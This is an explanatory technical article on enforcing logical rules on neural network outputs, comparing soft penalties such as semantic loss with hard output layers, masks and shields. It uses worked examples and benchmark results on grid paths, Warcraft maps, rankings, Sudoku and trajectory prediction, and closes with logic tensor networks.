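# Enforcing Logical Constraints on Neural Network Outputs with Symbolic Layers

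## What it means to enforce a logical rule on a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, rather than from hand-written instructions. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on examples. A trained network may do very well on average but occasionally give an answer that no competent person would, such as a route with a gap in the middle, a computer program that does not parse, or the label "stomach" without "digestive system" for an X-ray. Much of the work in neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with formal logic, aims to prevent such answers. Researchers write the requirement as a constraint, a rule in a formal language, and then change the network's training, its architecture or the system around it so that the outputs obey the constraint.

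### Outputs as probabilities

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. For each class, it computes a raw score x and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, commonly with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This number serves as the probability that the photograph belongs to the class, and the system predicts every class whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. A photograph can belong to several classes at once. The simplest design computes each class's probability separately, treating the classes as independent of one another given the photograph. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) calls this a fully independent layer.

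A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one and appends it to the text. An answer of two hundred tokens therefore takes two hundred choices, and a rule about the whole answer has to apply to all of them together.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the network is a policy that takes in the current situation and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. A policy for a train might choose between braking and accelerating. A rule for a policy usually concerns what happens after the action, which makes it harder to check than a rule about labels.

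### One rule, and an output that breaks it

In propositional logic, variables stand for statements that are either true or false, and formulas combine them using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". An assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a formula if it makes the formula true, and violates it otherwise. For example, the rule "if cat then animal" has two variables and so four possible assignments. Only the assignment where cat is true and animal is false violates it.

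Now suppose that an independent classifier gives a photograph 0.7 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal". With a threshold of 0.5 it predicts a cat that is not an animal. Multiplying the two probabilities out gives the chance of each assignment:

| Cat | Animal | Rule satisfied? | Probability from the network | Probability with the forbidden case removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.28 | 0.48 |
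| yes | no | no | 0.42 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| no | no | yes | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The forbidden case, "cat" without "animal", is the most probable of the four. In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021) call such a prediction a logical violation. They also define a hierarchy violation, which requires only that the narrower class score higher than the broader one. If "cat" scores 0.4 and "animal" 0.2, the system predicts neither, so there is no logical violation, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 would make it predict "cat" without "animal".

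Better training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An independent classifier that gives 0.9 to both classes still assigns a probability of 0.09 to the forbidden case. Real tasks also have many more labels, and n yes-or-no labels have 2ⁿ possible assignments, so nobody can write out such a table for a map with hundreds of road segments. Much of the field's technical work is on computing the right-hand column without the full table.

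### Where a rule can act

The earliest point at which designers can enforce a rule is in the training loss. They add a term that grows with the probability of a violation, 0.42 in the example, and training then lowers the probability of "cat" or raises that of "animal". Semantic loss and logic tensor networks both work this way. How well the method works depends on the task. *MultiplexNet* (2021) reports a test on photographs whose classes fall into groups (maple and oak are both trees), with a rule that required the network to settle on one group. A penalty built from that rule improved accuracy on single classes but had only a limited effect on how often the outputs obeyed the rule. A network with the hierarchy built in by hand obeyed it every time.

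A rule can also be built into the last layer, between the raw scores and the output. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz replace the score for "animal" with the larger of the "cat" and "animal" scores, so that 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.7, and any threshold that accepts "cat" also accepts "animal". Ahmed and colleagues instead set the probability of every forbidden assignment to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one, which gives the right-hand column of the table. Both layers enforce the same rule but return different probabilities. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAffNet* that adding a layer after training may give worse results than training it with the network, since the network never had to take the layer into account.

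For a language model, the rule can be applied at each generation step with a mask that sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero, a method called grammar-constrained decoding. *ChopChop* (2025) gives the general condition that the text so far must always be completable into a whole text that satisfies the constraint. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, worked with a small language model that turns English sentences into graphs of their meaning. With a limit of 68 tokens, masking only the tokens that were illegal at the current step left 6.5% of 1,132 test outputs invalid, because they reached the limit before the graph was complete. A decoder that kept a verified ending available at every step produced a valid graph for every sentence.

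A shield sits between an agent and its environment, checks each action the policy proposes, and substitutes a safe fallback when it cannot prove the action safe. In the train example from *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the shield lets the policy accelerate only if enough track remains to accelerate for one control interval and still stop in time.

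Finally, a system can enforce the rule on the finished output. It generates without constraints, checks the result, and repairs it or tries again if it fails. Zhang sampled eight answers per sentence from the same parser and kept a valid one. When the parser was trained on 600 sentences, 10.2% of inputs had no valid answer among the eight, thirteen times the share expected if attempts failed independently. The failures were concentrated on the same difficult sentences, so further attempts helped little. With the full training set of 9,057 sentences, the share fell to 0.4%.

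Zhang also applied the same rule during training, as a penalty. This raised the quality score by 3.6 to 11 points early on, but the lead shrank because ordinary training alone, on the 600 sentences, cut the probability of illegal tokens from 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of the run. This result comes from one small model on one task, but it suggests that a rule helps most when data are scarce. With plenty of data, a network seems to learn much of the rule without help, though it does not eliminate the last fraction of a per cent of probability on illegal tokens.

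### Soft and hard constraints

A soft constraint penalizes violations during training but does not prevent them in use. A hard constraint is built into the output step, so the system cannot produce an output that violates it. A rule enforced only through a penalty is no longer applied once training ends. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that even a network with zero penalty on the training data might break the rule on new inputs. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *HardNet++* that penalties do not guarantee adherence in use.

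Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) define the hard version exactly in *CASPER*. A network complies with a set of constraints if its predicted assignment satisfies them for every input in the input space. A satisfaction rate is only the share of outputs that obey the rule in some test, so a network that scores 100% on ten thousand photographs may still break the rule on the next one. Compliance covers every possible photograph, so it has to be proved. Some uses require that proof, such as a system that recommends combinations of medicines. In this example from *CASPER*, one pair with a known contraindication invalidates the whole recommendation, however good the others are.

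Of the five places to enforce a rule, only the loss always yields soft constraints. An exact layer, a mask or a shield yields hard constraints, but only on what it checks. A check on finished output yields a hard constraint only if the system returns nothing when every attempt fails, and many systems return an output anyway.

*Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) showed that hard constraints were computationally feasible, but found that their theoretical advantages did not materialise and that penalties did just as well. More recent results favour hard constraints, at least when the measure is validity. On 30×30 game maps, Konathala and colleagues' layer produced a valid path every time, while the approximate methods did so in fewer than 7% of cases and the older exact methods ran out of time.

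### The form of every guarantee

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification, the proof that a system meets a mathematical requirement, as a question with three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ. The answer is yes if S satisfies Φ in E. A guarantee about a neural network has the same form. It is a claim that the output satisfies a formula, given certain assumptions about what the symbols mean and how the environment behaves.

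The guarantee for "if cat then animal" requires almost no assumptions, because the rule concerns only the network's own labels. It therefore holds for any photograph, but it does not ensure that a photograph labeled "cat" shows a cat.

Shields cover more of the world and need more assumptions to do so. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) deals with agents whose sensors err. It proves that if the true pattern of perception errors lies within an assumed set, then any action the shield allows is admissible with at least a stated probability. A second probability covers the chance that the set contains the true pattern. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for whole AI systems, has the same condition, since its proof certificates hold relative to a model of the world. A guarantee that assumes very little seems bound to cover very little.

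### How a guarantee can hold and still disappoint

**The formula is too weak.** A photograph of a tractor satisfies the rule if it is labeled "cat" and "animal", or if it has no labels, so a classifier that never predicts a label has a perfect satisfaction rate. Enforcement can even add errors. If the photograph that scored 0.7 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal" shows a tractor, the layer that takes the larger score turns one wrong label into two. For some requirements, nobody knows how to write a stricter rule. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and they suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead, for instance by a minimum distance from any object. Proof doesn't solve this problem, because, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues about software, proving that a program meets its requirement does not show that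 the requirement captures what people wanted. Stricter rules can also degrade performance if they are incorrect or overly restrictive, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes.

A network can obey a rule perfectly even when its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving system with the rule that the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. From a dashcam image, the network estimates a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two estimates are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Training usually corrects only this final decision, because labeling every pedestrian and light is expensive. A network that reports a red light whenever a person is in the road therefore makes the same decisions as one that recognizes pedestrians correctly,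 gets the same training score and obeys the rule just as perfectly. The link between a symbol's name and what triggers it is called the symbol's grounding, and a wrong grounding that still gives right answers is called a reasoning shortcut. The guarantee covers only the variable named "pedestrian", which may not correspond to people in the road.

A shield can fail even when its proof is correct, if the proof's assumptions are false. A train at speed v that brakes at a constant rate B needs a distance of v²/2B to stop. At 20 metres per second, with an assumed braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, that is 200 metres. If a downhill slope reduces the actual rate to 0.8, the train needs 250 metres. A shield that relies on the assumed rate may let the train run on until 200 metres remain, and the train then overshoots by 50 metres. Feng and colleagues have the shield estimate braking response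 and slope while the train runs, with statistical guarantees on the estimates. This replaces strong assumptions with milder ones, such as a limit on how abruptly the slope can change. Seshia and colleagues recommend that a system monitor its own assumptions while it runs, but they concede that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter.

### Two answers

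One view is that these methods give real assurance about behaviour. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz present built-in rules as an alternative to testing, which cannot guarantee anything, and to verification after training, which scales badly. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that because neural systems have inherent limits, symbolic approaches to assurance "will remain essential". The case seems strongest when the property that matters is exact. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists several such properties for AI agents: which systems an agent may enter, which resources it may read or write, and how much data may leave.

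The opposing view is that these methods cover only what someone has managed to write down, which leaves out most of what people want from a capable system. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism towards claims that such approaches will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. *AI Security Priorities* grants that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks, but argues that securing the definable parts still removes many of the ways an agent could exploit a system. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the important behaviour the theorems can cover, and less about the theorems themselves.

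## Path prediction on a grid: the same rule as a penalty and as a hard layer

Path prediction suits a comparison between soft and hard constraints because one missing segment makes the whole path invalid, and a computer can easily check whether a path is unbroken. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, trained a small network to find shortest paths on a four-by-four grid of points, where 24 segments join neighbouring points. For each example they removed a third of the segments at random and chose two points that were still connected. The network takes 16 inputs that mark the endpoints and 24 that mark the removed segments. It returns a probability for each of the 24 segments, and the predicted path consists of the segments whose probability exceeds 0.5.

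The constraint requires these segments to form a simple path between the endpoints, meaning one unbroken line that visits no point twice. Twenty-four yes-or-no outputs allow about 16.8 million combinations. On a complete grid, only 184 of them are simple paths between two opposite corners, and 20 of the 184 have the minimum length of six segments. So the rule excludes almost every possible output, but it does not require the shortest path, which the network has to learn to choose from examples.

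Xu and colleagues generated 1,600 examples and used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. Their plain network, with five layers of 50 units, got 85.9% of individual segments right, but it produced a valid path for only 7.0% of the test examples and the correct path for 5.6%. Part of the reason is that 24 independent answers, each correct 85.9% of the time, would all be correct only 2.6% of the time.

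The independent output layer is itself another source of errors. Suppose the network has not learned enough to choose between a northern route and a southern one, and the two routes share no segment. Its best prediction is a probability near 0.5 for every segment of both routes. Tiny differences then determine which segments pass the threshold, and the result is usually a mix of segments from both routes or no segments.

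An ordinary shortest-path algorithm solves this task perfectly. Xu and colleagues chose it to show how a rule affects learning, and deliberately kept the networks simple.

### The rule as a penalty

Semantic loss turns the rule into a number that training can reduce. Let α be a formula over n yes-or-no outputs, and let p₁ to pₙ be the network's probabilities for them. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

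L(α, p) = −log Σ [ ∏ pᵢ over the true outputs × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) over the false outputs ],

where the sum runs over every assignment that satisfies α. Each product is the probability of one assignment if the outputs are independent. The sum is therefore the chance that the network's outputs, drawn at random from its own probabilities, obey the rule. Logicians call a satisfying assignment a model of the formula, so this sum is the formula's weighted model count. The loss is zero when the count is 1, and it grows without limit as the count approaches zero.

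Take the rule "exactly one of three outputs is true" and a network that returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Outputs that are true | Calculation | Probability | Probability after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.392 | 0.775 |
| Second only | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Third only | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.142 |
| None, or more than one | remainder | 0.494 | 0 |

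The weighted model count is 0.392 + 0.042 + 0.072 = 0.506, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.506 = 0.68. The last column is for the hard layer, described below.

Training changes the outputs in the direction that reduces the loss. A small increase in the first output raises the count at a rate of 0.18, while small increases in the second and third lower it at rates of 0.37 and 0.38. The penalty therefore pushes the first output up and the other two down. This reinforces the answer the network already favours, because the formula does not include the right answer. The right answer has to come from the ordinary loss on labelled examples, to which Xu and colleagues add the semantic loss multiplied by a weight. For the grid, they tried seven weights and chose 0.5.

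This push towards a definite answer helps when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with labels for only 100 images, and applied the rule "exactly one of ten classes" to the unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image had a label, the penalty changed almost nothing (99.34% against 99.36%), because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule. Much of the gain may come simply from making predictions more confident, since a generic penalty on uncertain predictions, with no logical rule, reached 96.3% with the same 100 labels.

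Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, found a similar pattern in text. Their networks picked out entities and the relations between them, under rules about which kinds of entity each relation can join. On one collection of texts, semantic loss raised the score from 4.9 to 12.0 with three labelled examples per relation, and from 33.0 to 38.5 with 75, a proportionally much smaller gain. Zhang's parser also gained most from its training penalty when it had few sentences.

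### Why this formula

Many other formulas would also reward outputs that obey a rule. Xu and colleagues prove that theirs is the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets a list of requirements:

- A formula that is always true costs nothing.
- A stricter formula never costs less than a looser one.
- A rule about a single output costs the same as a training label for that output, which is −log p or −log(1 − p).
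- The costs of two rules about separate outputs add up.
- For two rules that cannot both hold, the quantities K to the power −L add up, for some constant K.

Two symmetry conditions also ensure that the names of the outputs and the choice of which value counts as "true" make no difference.

The proof shows that K to the power −L, where L is the loss, defines a probability distribution over assignments. It equals 1 for a formula that is always true, multiplies across separate outputs as probabilities of independent events do, and adds across rules that exclude each other. The requirement about single outputs sets each output's probability to p, which leaves only one possible distribution, so the loss must be the negative logarithm of the rule's probability.

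The theorem is sound, but its requirements already contain most of its conclusion. Accepting the last item on the list nearly amounts to accepting that the loss is a probability in another form. The item about separate outputs assumes that the network's outputs are independent, an assumption the hard layer later drops.

Under the strictness requirement, two formulas that are true in exactly the same cases have equal losses, because each implies the other and so neither can have a smaller loss. A designer can therefore write "exactly one" as a list of three allowed cases or as "at least one, and no two together", and the loss is 0.68 either way. Fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, lacks this property. With the fuzzy operators that Xu and colleagues tried, the list of cases scores 0.2 out of 1 on the outputs above, while the other wording scores 1.

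### Compiling the rule into a circuit

The valid assignments for "exactly one of three" are easy to list by hand, but the list of valid paths is far longer and changes with the endpoints. Computing a weighted model count is intractable in general, so Xu and colleagues first compile the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that reuses shared parts of the calculation.

For the "exactly one" rule, as an example, we go through the outputs in order and keep two running numbers: the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has.

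1. After the first output (0.7), "none" stands at 0.3 and "one" at 0.7.
2. After the second (0.2), "none" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. "One" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, because either the first output was true and the second is false, or the reverse.
3. After the third (0.3), "one" is 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.506.

The result matches the table, but the circuit's work grows more slowly. For n outputs, the list needs n products of n factors each, while the circuit needs a few operations per output. With a thousand classes, that is a million factors for the list and a few thousand operations for the circuit.

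Two properties make the arithmetic correct. First, the branches of every "or" gate must exclude each other (determinism). For example, if A and B have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, adding them to get the probability of "A or B" gives 0.9, which counts twice the case where both are true. Rewriting the formula as "A, or B without A" gives the right answer, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Second, the inputs of every "and" gate must concern different variables (decomposability), because multiplying probabilities is only right for independent events. A program called a compiler rewrites the formula until both properties hold. Replacing each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition then gives the weighted model count in one pass from the inputs to the top. A second pass, from the top down, gives the slope for each output, which training needs.

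For the grid, Xu and colleagues compiled the simple paths between each pair of endpoints into a circuit, added the condition that the input names that pair, and joined the resulting circuits with "or". They had to do this only once because the same combined circuit serves every training example. In the worst case, a circuit is exponentially larger than the formula it came from, but Ahmed and colleagues report in their 2024 chapter that rules in practice tend to contain repeated sub-problems that keep the circuit manageable.

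### The rule as a layer

The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues uses the same kind of circuit at the output step as well as in training. It computes

p(y) = q(y) · c(y) / Z.

Here q(y) is the probability the network gives to output y before the rule is applied, c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of q(y)·c(y) over all outputs. If the components of y are independent under q, Z is the weighted model count. In the example, Z is 0.506, and dividing the probabilities of the three valid outputs by it gives 0.775, 0.083 and 0.142. The system then returns the most probable output.

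For this rule, the layer computes the softmax function, the standard last layer for a classifier that picks one class out of many. Dividing each output's odds, p/(1 − p), by the sum of all three odds gives the same three numbers. Softmax already enforces "exactly one" as a hard constraint, and the semantic probabilistic layer extends the idea to any propositional formula that a compiler can handle.

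The layer and the penalty change the training loss in opposite directions. Suppose the first of the three outputs is correct. Without any rule, the loss on this example is −ln 0.392 = 0.936. Semantic loss adds some multiple of 0.681, while the layer subtracts 0.681, giving −ln 0.775 = 0.255. Training with the layer therefore doesn't reward the network for keeping its raw outputs valid, since the layer removes the invalid ones anyway, and the network can use its limited capacity to choose among the valid ones.

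### Dropping the independence assumption

Semantic loss treats the network's outputs as independent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of two outputs must be true. The weighted model count, p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂, reaches 1 only if one output is 1 and the other is 0. A network can therefore bring the penalty to zero only by being certain, even about a photograph that could show either thing. The hard layer turns outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 into an even split between the two valid answers and gives the invalid answers zero probability.

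Renormalising does not fully remove the independence assumption. For example, a cat and a dog might appear in photographs either together or not at all, equally often, with no rule connecting them. Independent outputs of 0.5 each spread the probability evenly over all four combinations, and with no rule to exclude any of them, renormalising changes nothing. Ahmed and colleagues therefore allow q to be a weighted mixture of several independent distributions. Two are enough in this example, one in which both animals are present and one in which neither is. On the grid, one component can represent the northern route and another the southern, so that the probability no longer falls on combinations of parts of both. The network computes the mixture's weights and probabilities for each input.

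They also build a single-circuit version. For the rules "if cat then animal" and "if dog then animal", the compiled circuit splits at the top into two cases: either "cat" or "dog" (or both) is true, so "animal" must be true, or neither is, and "animal" can take either value. The network supplies a weight for each branch, such as 0.8 and 0.2. The weights at each gate sum to one, so the result needs no renormalising. The circuit contains only valid assignments, so every such weighting gives a distribution over valid outputs.

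To make this version flexible enough, Ahmed and colleagues add duplicate gates with their own weights. These duplicates break determinism, so finding the most probable output requires an approximation. The returned path is still valid, but a more probable valid path may exist.

### Results on the grid

In 2022 Ahmed and colleagues repeated the grid task with the layer, using the same dataset and network sizes. The table below combines their results with those from Xu and colleagues and the 2024 chapter. Figures are percentages of the test set, except in the last column, which gives the share of valid paths that were also correct.

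| Method | Segments correct | Path valid | Path exactly correct | Correct among valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 85.9 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 80 |
| Semantic loss | 83.1 | 69.9 | 28.5 | 41 |
| Semantic loss plus entropy penalty | 83.0 | 91.6 | 30.1 | 33 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 88.5 | 100 | 37.6 | 38 |

Semantic loss rewards a high total probability on valid paths, however that probability is spread among them. The entropy penalty in the third row addresses this weakness by raising the loss when a network spreads its probability over many valid paths, which pushes the network to concentrate it on one.

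The 2022 paper reports that semantic loss alone produces valid paths 75.2% of the time. The 2024 chapter gives 69.9%, as Xu and colleagues did, and attributes 75.2% to a variant that penalises uncertainty over all outputs, valid or not. The 2022 paper seems to have taken its figure from the wrong row. The comparison with the layer has the same outcome with either figure.

Accuracy rose much less than validity. Semantic loss raised the share of valid outputs by 63 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs by only 23. Replacing the penalty with the layer added another 30 points to validity and 9 to accuracy. Most of the newly valid paths were wrong because, although they connected the right endpoints without a break, they were longer than necessary.

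### Sushi rankings and Warcraft maps

Xu and colleagues ran a second test on the preferences of 5,000 people over ten kinds of sushi. The network receives a person's ranking of six kinds and predicts the ranking of the other four. It has 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each combination of item and position, and the rule requires exactly one item in each position and one position for each item. Of the 65,536 possible outputs, 24 satisfy the rule.

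The plain network produced a valid ranking for 2.7% of people and the correct one for 1.0%. It got 75.8% of individual outputs right, but answering "no" everywhere would get 75% right. With semantic loss, 55.3% of rankings were valid and 13.6% were correct in the original experiment, and the later papers report 69.8% and 15.0%. With the layer, 100% were valid and 20.8% were correct. Picking a valid ranking at random would also give 100% validity, and it would be correct for 4.2% of people. The layer is correct about five times as often, but about four in five of its rankings are still wrong.

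The Warcraft task is closer to a real perception problem. The input is an image of a 12-by-12 map made of terrain tiles from the game Warcraft II. Each type of terrain has a weight for how hard it is to cross. Water has a higher weight than earth, for instance. The network has to predict the route with the lowest total weight from the top left corner to the bottom right, without being given the weights. The network is ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition design with 18 layers.

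| Method on Warcraft maps (2022) | Segments correct | Path valid | Path exactly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 97.7 | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| Semantic loss | 97.7 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 96.3 | 100 | 78.2 |

On these maps, the penalty added only about four points to validity, compared with 63 on the small grid. The 2024 chapter, in which the network predicts the points on the path instead of the segments, reports a larger gain from semantic loss, from 56.9% to 67.4% valid. The layer's advantage was much larger on these maps than on the grid.

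The layer found the most correct paths but scored lowest on individual segments, because two different simple paths with the same endpoints differ in at least four segments. A valid but wrong answer therefore has several errors, while an invalid answer may lack only one segment and score almost perfectly despite being useless as a route. Ahmed and colleagues add that the layer's wrong paths tend to have nearly the same total cost as the best path. They support this with example maps but give no summary figure.

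The rule for these maps includes a length limit that is easy to overlook. Ahmed and colleagues allowed only paths of fewer than 29 segments, a bound they took from the training maps. The most direct route has 22 segments, so the limit leaves room for modest detours. But if a new map had a lake so wide that the best route needed 30 segments, the layer would give that route a probability of exactly zero and return a worse one. A penalty based on the same rule would only discourage the best route.

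### When every output is valid

A validity check can detect a plain network's broken paths. On the Warcraft maps, 56.9% of the plain network's paths were valid and 55.0% were exactly correct, so about 97% of the valid paths were correct. An operator could have used the paths that passed the check and sent the rest to a person. With the layer, every path is valid and 78% are correct, so the operator gets more correct paths but can no longer use a validity check to find the wrong ones. The layer's probability for the chosen path could serve as a warning instead, but the published scores cover only validity and accuracy, so they do not show how reliable that warning would be.

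Two hard layers can also differ in accuracy even when both always produce valid outputs. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with an earlier one by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz on twelve classification tasks with hierarchies of 56 to 4,130 classes. Both layers obeyed the hierarchy every time. On images of microalgae, the older layer got every label right for 48.2% of examples and the new one for 58.7%. On one set of gene data, the shares were only 3.1% and 3.8%, although every prediction obeyed the hierarchy.

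A penalty can also teach a network to satisfy the rule in an unhelpful way. In their 2024 chapter, Ahmed and colleagues added semantic loss to a network that generates levels for the game Super Mario Bros. The rules required the tiles that make up a pipe to fit together. For example, a top-left pipe tile had to have a matching body tile below it. When the penalty was heavy, the network generated levels without any pipes, which satisfied all the rules. In other runs it put pipes in the same places every time. The remedy was to start the penalty only after the network had learned to make sensible levels, then increase it gradually. This almost doubled the validity of the levels and kept about 82% of the pipe tiles.

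### Larger tasks and numerical rules since 2022

The results above come from small networks, with at most 18 layers, and from problems that a conventional program could solve if it knew the terrain costs. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) still treats the semantic probabilistic layer as a representative state-of-the-art method for propositional rules. Newer work has extended the approach to larger problems and to rules about numbers.

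Konathala and colleagues returned to the Warcraft maps in two sizes, 12 by 12 and 30 by 30. Their layer does not sum over valid outputs. A compilation step first determines which values each output can still take, given the outputs before it in a fixed order. The layer then goes through the outputs in that order and picks the most probable value that is still possible. At least one value is always possible, so the result always satisfies the rule.

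The drawback of this method is that it settles early outputs without regard to later ones. Suppose two outputs must not both be true and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The layer accepts the first because 0.6 is more than half, and then has to reject the second. If the outputs are independent, this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Rejecting the first and accepting the second is also valid and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is six times as high.

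On the 12-by-12 maps, this layer always produced a valid path, and the path was optimal for 78.7% of maps. This is close to the 78.2% from 2022, which counts only matches with the one recorded path. On the 30-by-30 maps, all of the layer's paths were valid, but only 12.1% were optimal. The plain network produced valid paths for 6.4% of these larger maps and optimal paths for 5.1%.

In the same tests, the semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example, even on the 12-by-12 maps it had handled in 2022. The difference seems to come largely from how the researchers wrote the rule. Konathala and colleagues described a path as a step-by-step walk that may revisit squares, and removed any loops before scoring. Ahmed and colleagues compiled the set of simple paths directly and limited their length. Equivalent formulas receive the same semantic loss, but different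 ways of setting up the same problem can take very different amounts of computing time.

Konathala and colleagues also tested the layer's effects in training and in use separately. A network that trained without the layer and had it added afterwards found the cheapest path on 78.3% of the smaller maps, 0.4 points less than one that trained with it. That gap is the loss of quality that Zhao and colleagues warn about. A network that trained with the layer and then had it removed produced valid paths for 60.5% of maps, slightly below the 62.5% of a network that never had one. The network did not learn to follow the rule without the layer, as one would expect if training behind a hard layer gives no reward for valid raw outputs.

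Arithmetic on handwritten digits shows that an output can satisfy the rule and still be wrong, and that this can happen more often as the problem grows. In one task, the system reads up to 1,024 digits and returns their sum, and the rule requires the sum to match the digits as the network read them. If the network reads each digit correctly 99.5% of the time, it reads all 1,024 correctly only 0.6% of the time, although the sum always matches its reading. In a related task, adding two 100-digit numbers, Konathala and colleagues' layer was right 13.8% of the time. A rival method that lacks the general guarantee and uses a hand-designed procedure for carrying digits was right 28.0% of the time.

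They also tested the layer on Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. One network reads the digits, a second fills in the board, and a third blanks out doubtful cells before a conventional exact solver finishes the puzzle. With the layer on the second network, 66.0% of its boards were right, against 25.2% for the best competing method. After the solver finished, the lead narrowed to 84.7% against 81.0%. The results were similar when a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, replaced the second network, so the method is not limited to small networks.

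Someone also has to write the rules. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) starts from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records how concepts relate, for instance that every cat is an animal. It compiles the ontology into a circuit that it uses for both semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer. In fields that already maintain an ontology, this could spare designers much of the work of writing formulas by hand.

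Propositional logic cannot directly express rules about quantities, such as a position on a map. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) handles equations and certain inequalities with a layer that projects the network's predicted distribution onto the values that satisfy them, so every sample from the projected distribution obeys the constraint.

Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, extend the semantic probabilistic layer to rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", which can describe a map with several obstacles. As before, the layer multiplies the network's distribution by 1 inside the allowed region and by 0 outside it, then divides by the total. For continuous quantities that total is an integral, the counterpart of the weighted model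 count. The layer cuts the region into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and integrates a polynomial over each one exactly. It does the slowest part of this computation once, before training, and reuses the result for every input. In one test on a single region, this took under ten seconds for 10,000 inputs, against up to an hour for an approximate method based on random sampling.

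Kurscheidt and colleagues tested the layer on aerial recordings of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Stanford University campus. They marked by hand the areas of two scenes that nobody could cross, and trained networks to predict a later position from five earlier points. A network with a standard output, a mixture of bell curves, put about 20% of its probability in forbidden areas in one scene and about 15% in the other. For some trajectories the share reached 70%. The new layer put none there. It also gave a higher probability to the positions where people actually went, perhaps because the rule carried information that the network would otherwise have had to learn from a limited number of trajectories. If a new obstacle appears after training and someone marks it on the map, the layer can compute exactly how much of its predicted probability falls there.

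## Logic tensor networks: rules with degrees of truth

A rule about a path on a grid concerns the outputs for one input, but other rules connect many objects. "Friendship is mutual" covers every pair of people in a group, and "everyone has a friend" requires a search through the group for each person. First-order logic can express such rules because it adds objects, relations between objects, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" to propositional logic. In propositional logic, "friendship is mutual" would need about half a million copies for 1,000 people, one for each pair.

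*Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) proposed a way to train neural networks on first-order rules. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) extended it in a longer paper with the same title. Designers write the rules in Real Logic, a form of first-order logic in which every statement has a fuzzy truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

### Networks as predicates

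In Real Logic, an object such as a photograph is an array of numbers. A predicate such as "cat" is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an object and returns a truth value. If the network returns 0.9 for a photograph, the statement "this is a cat" has the truth value 0.9. This function is the symbol's grounding. It is learned in training, so only the examples and the rules make the "cat" network's output correspond to cats.

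The connectives are arithmetic operations on truth values. Logicians have proposed several sets of them:

| Connective | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) |
| a or b | a + b − ab | min(1, a + b) | max(a, b) |
| if a then b | 1 − a + ab | min(1, 1 − a + b) | max(1 − a, b) |

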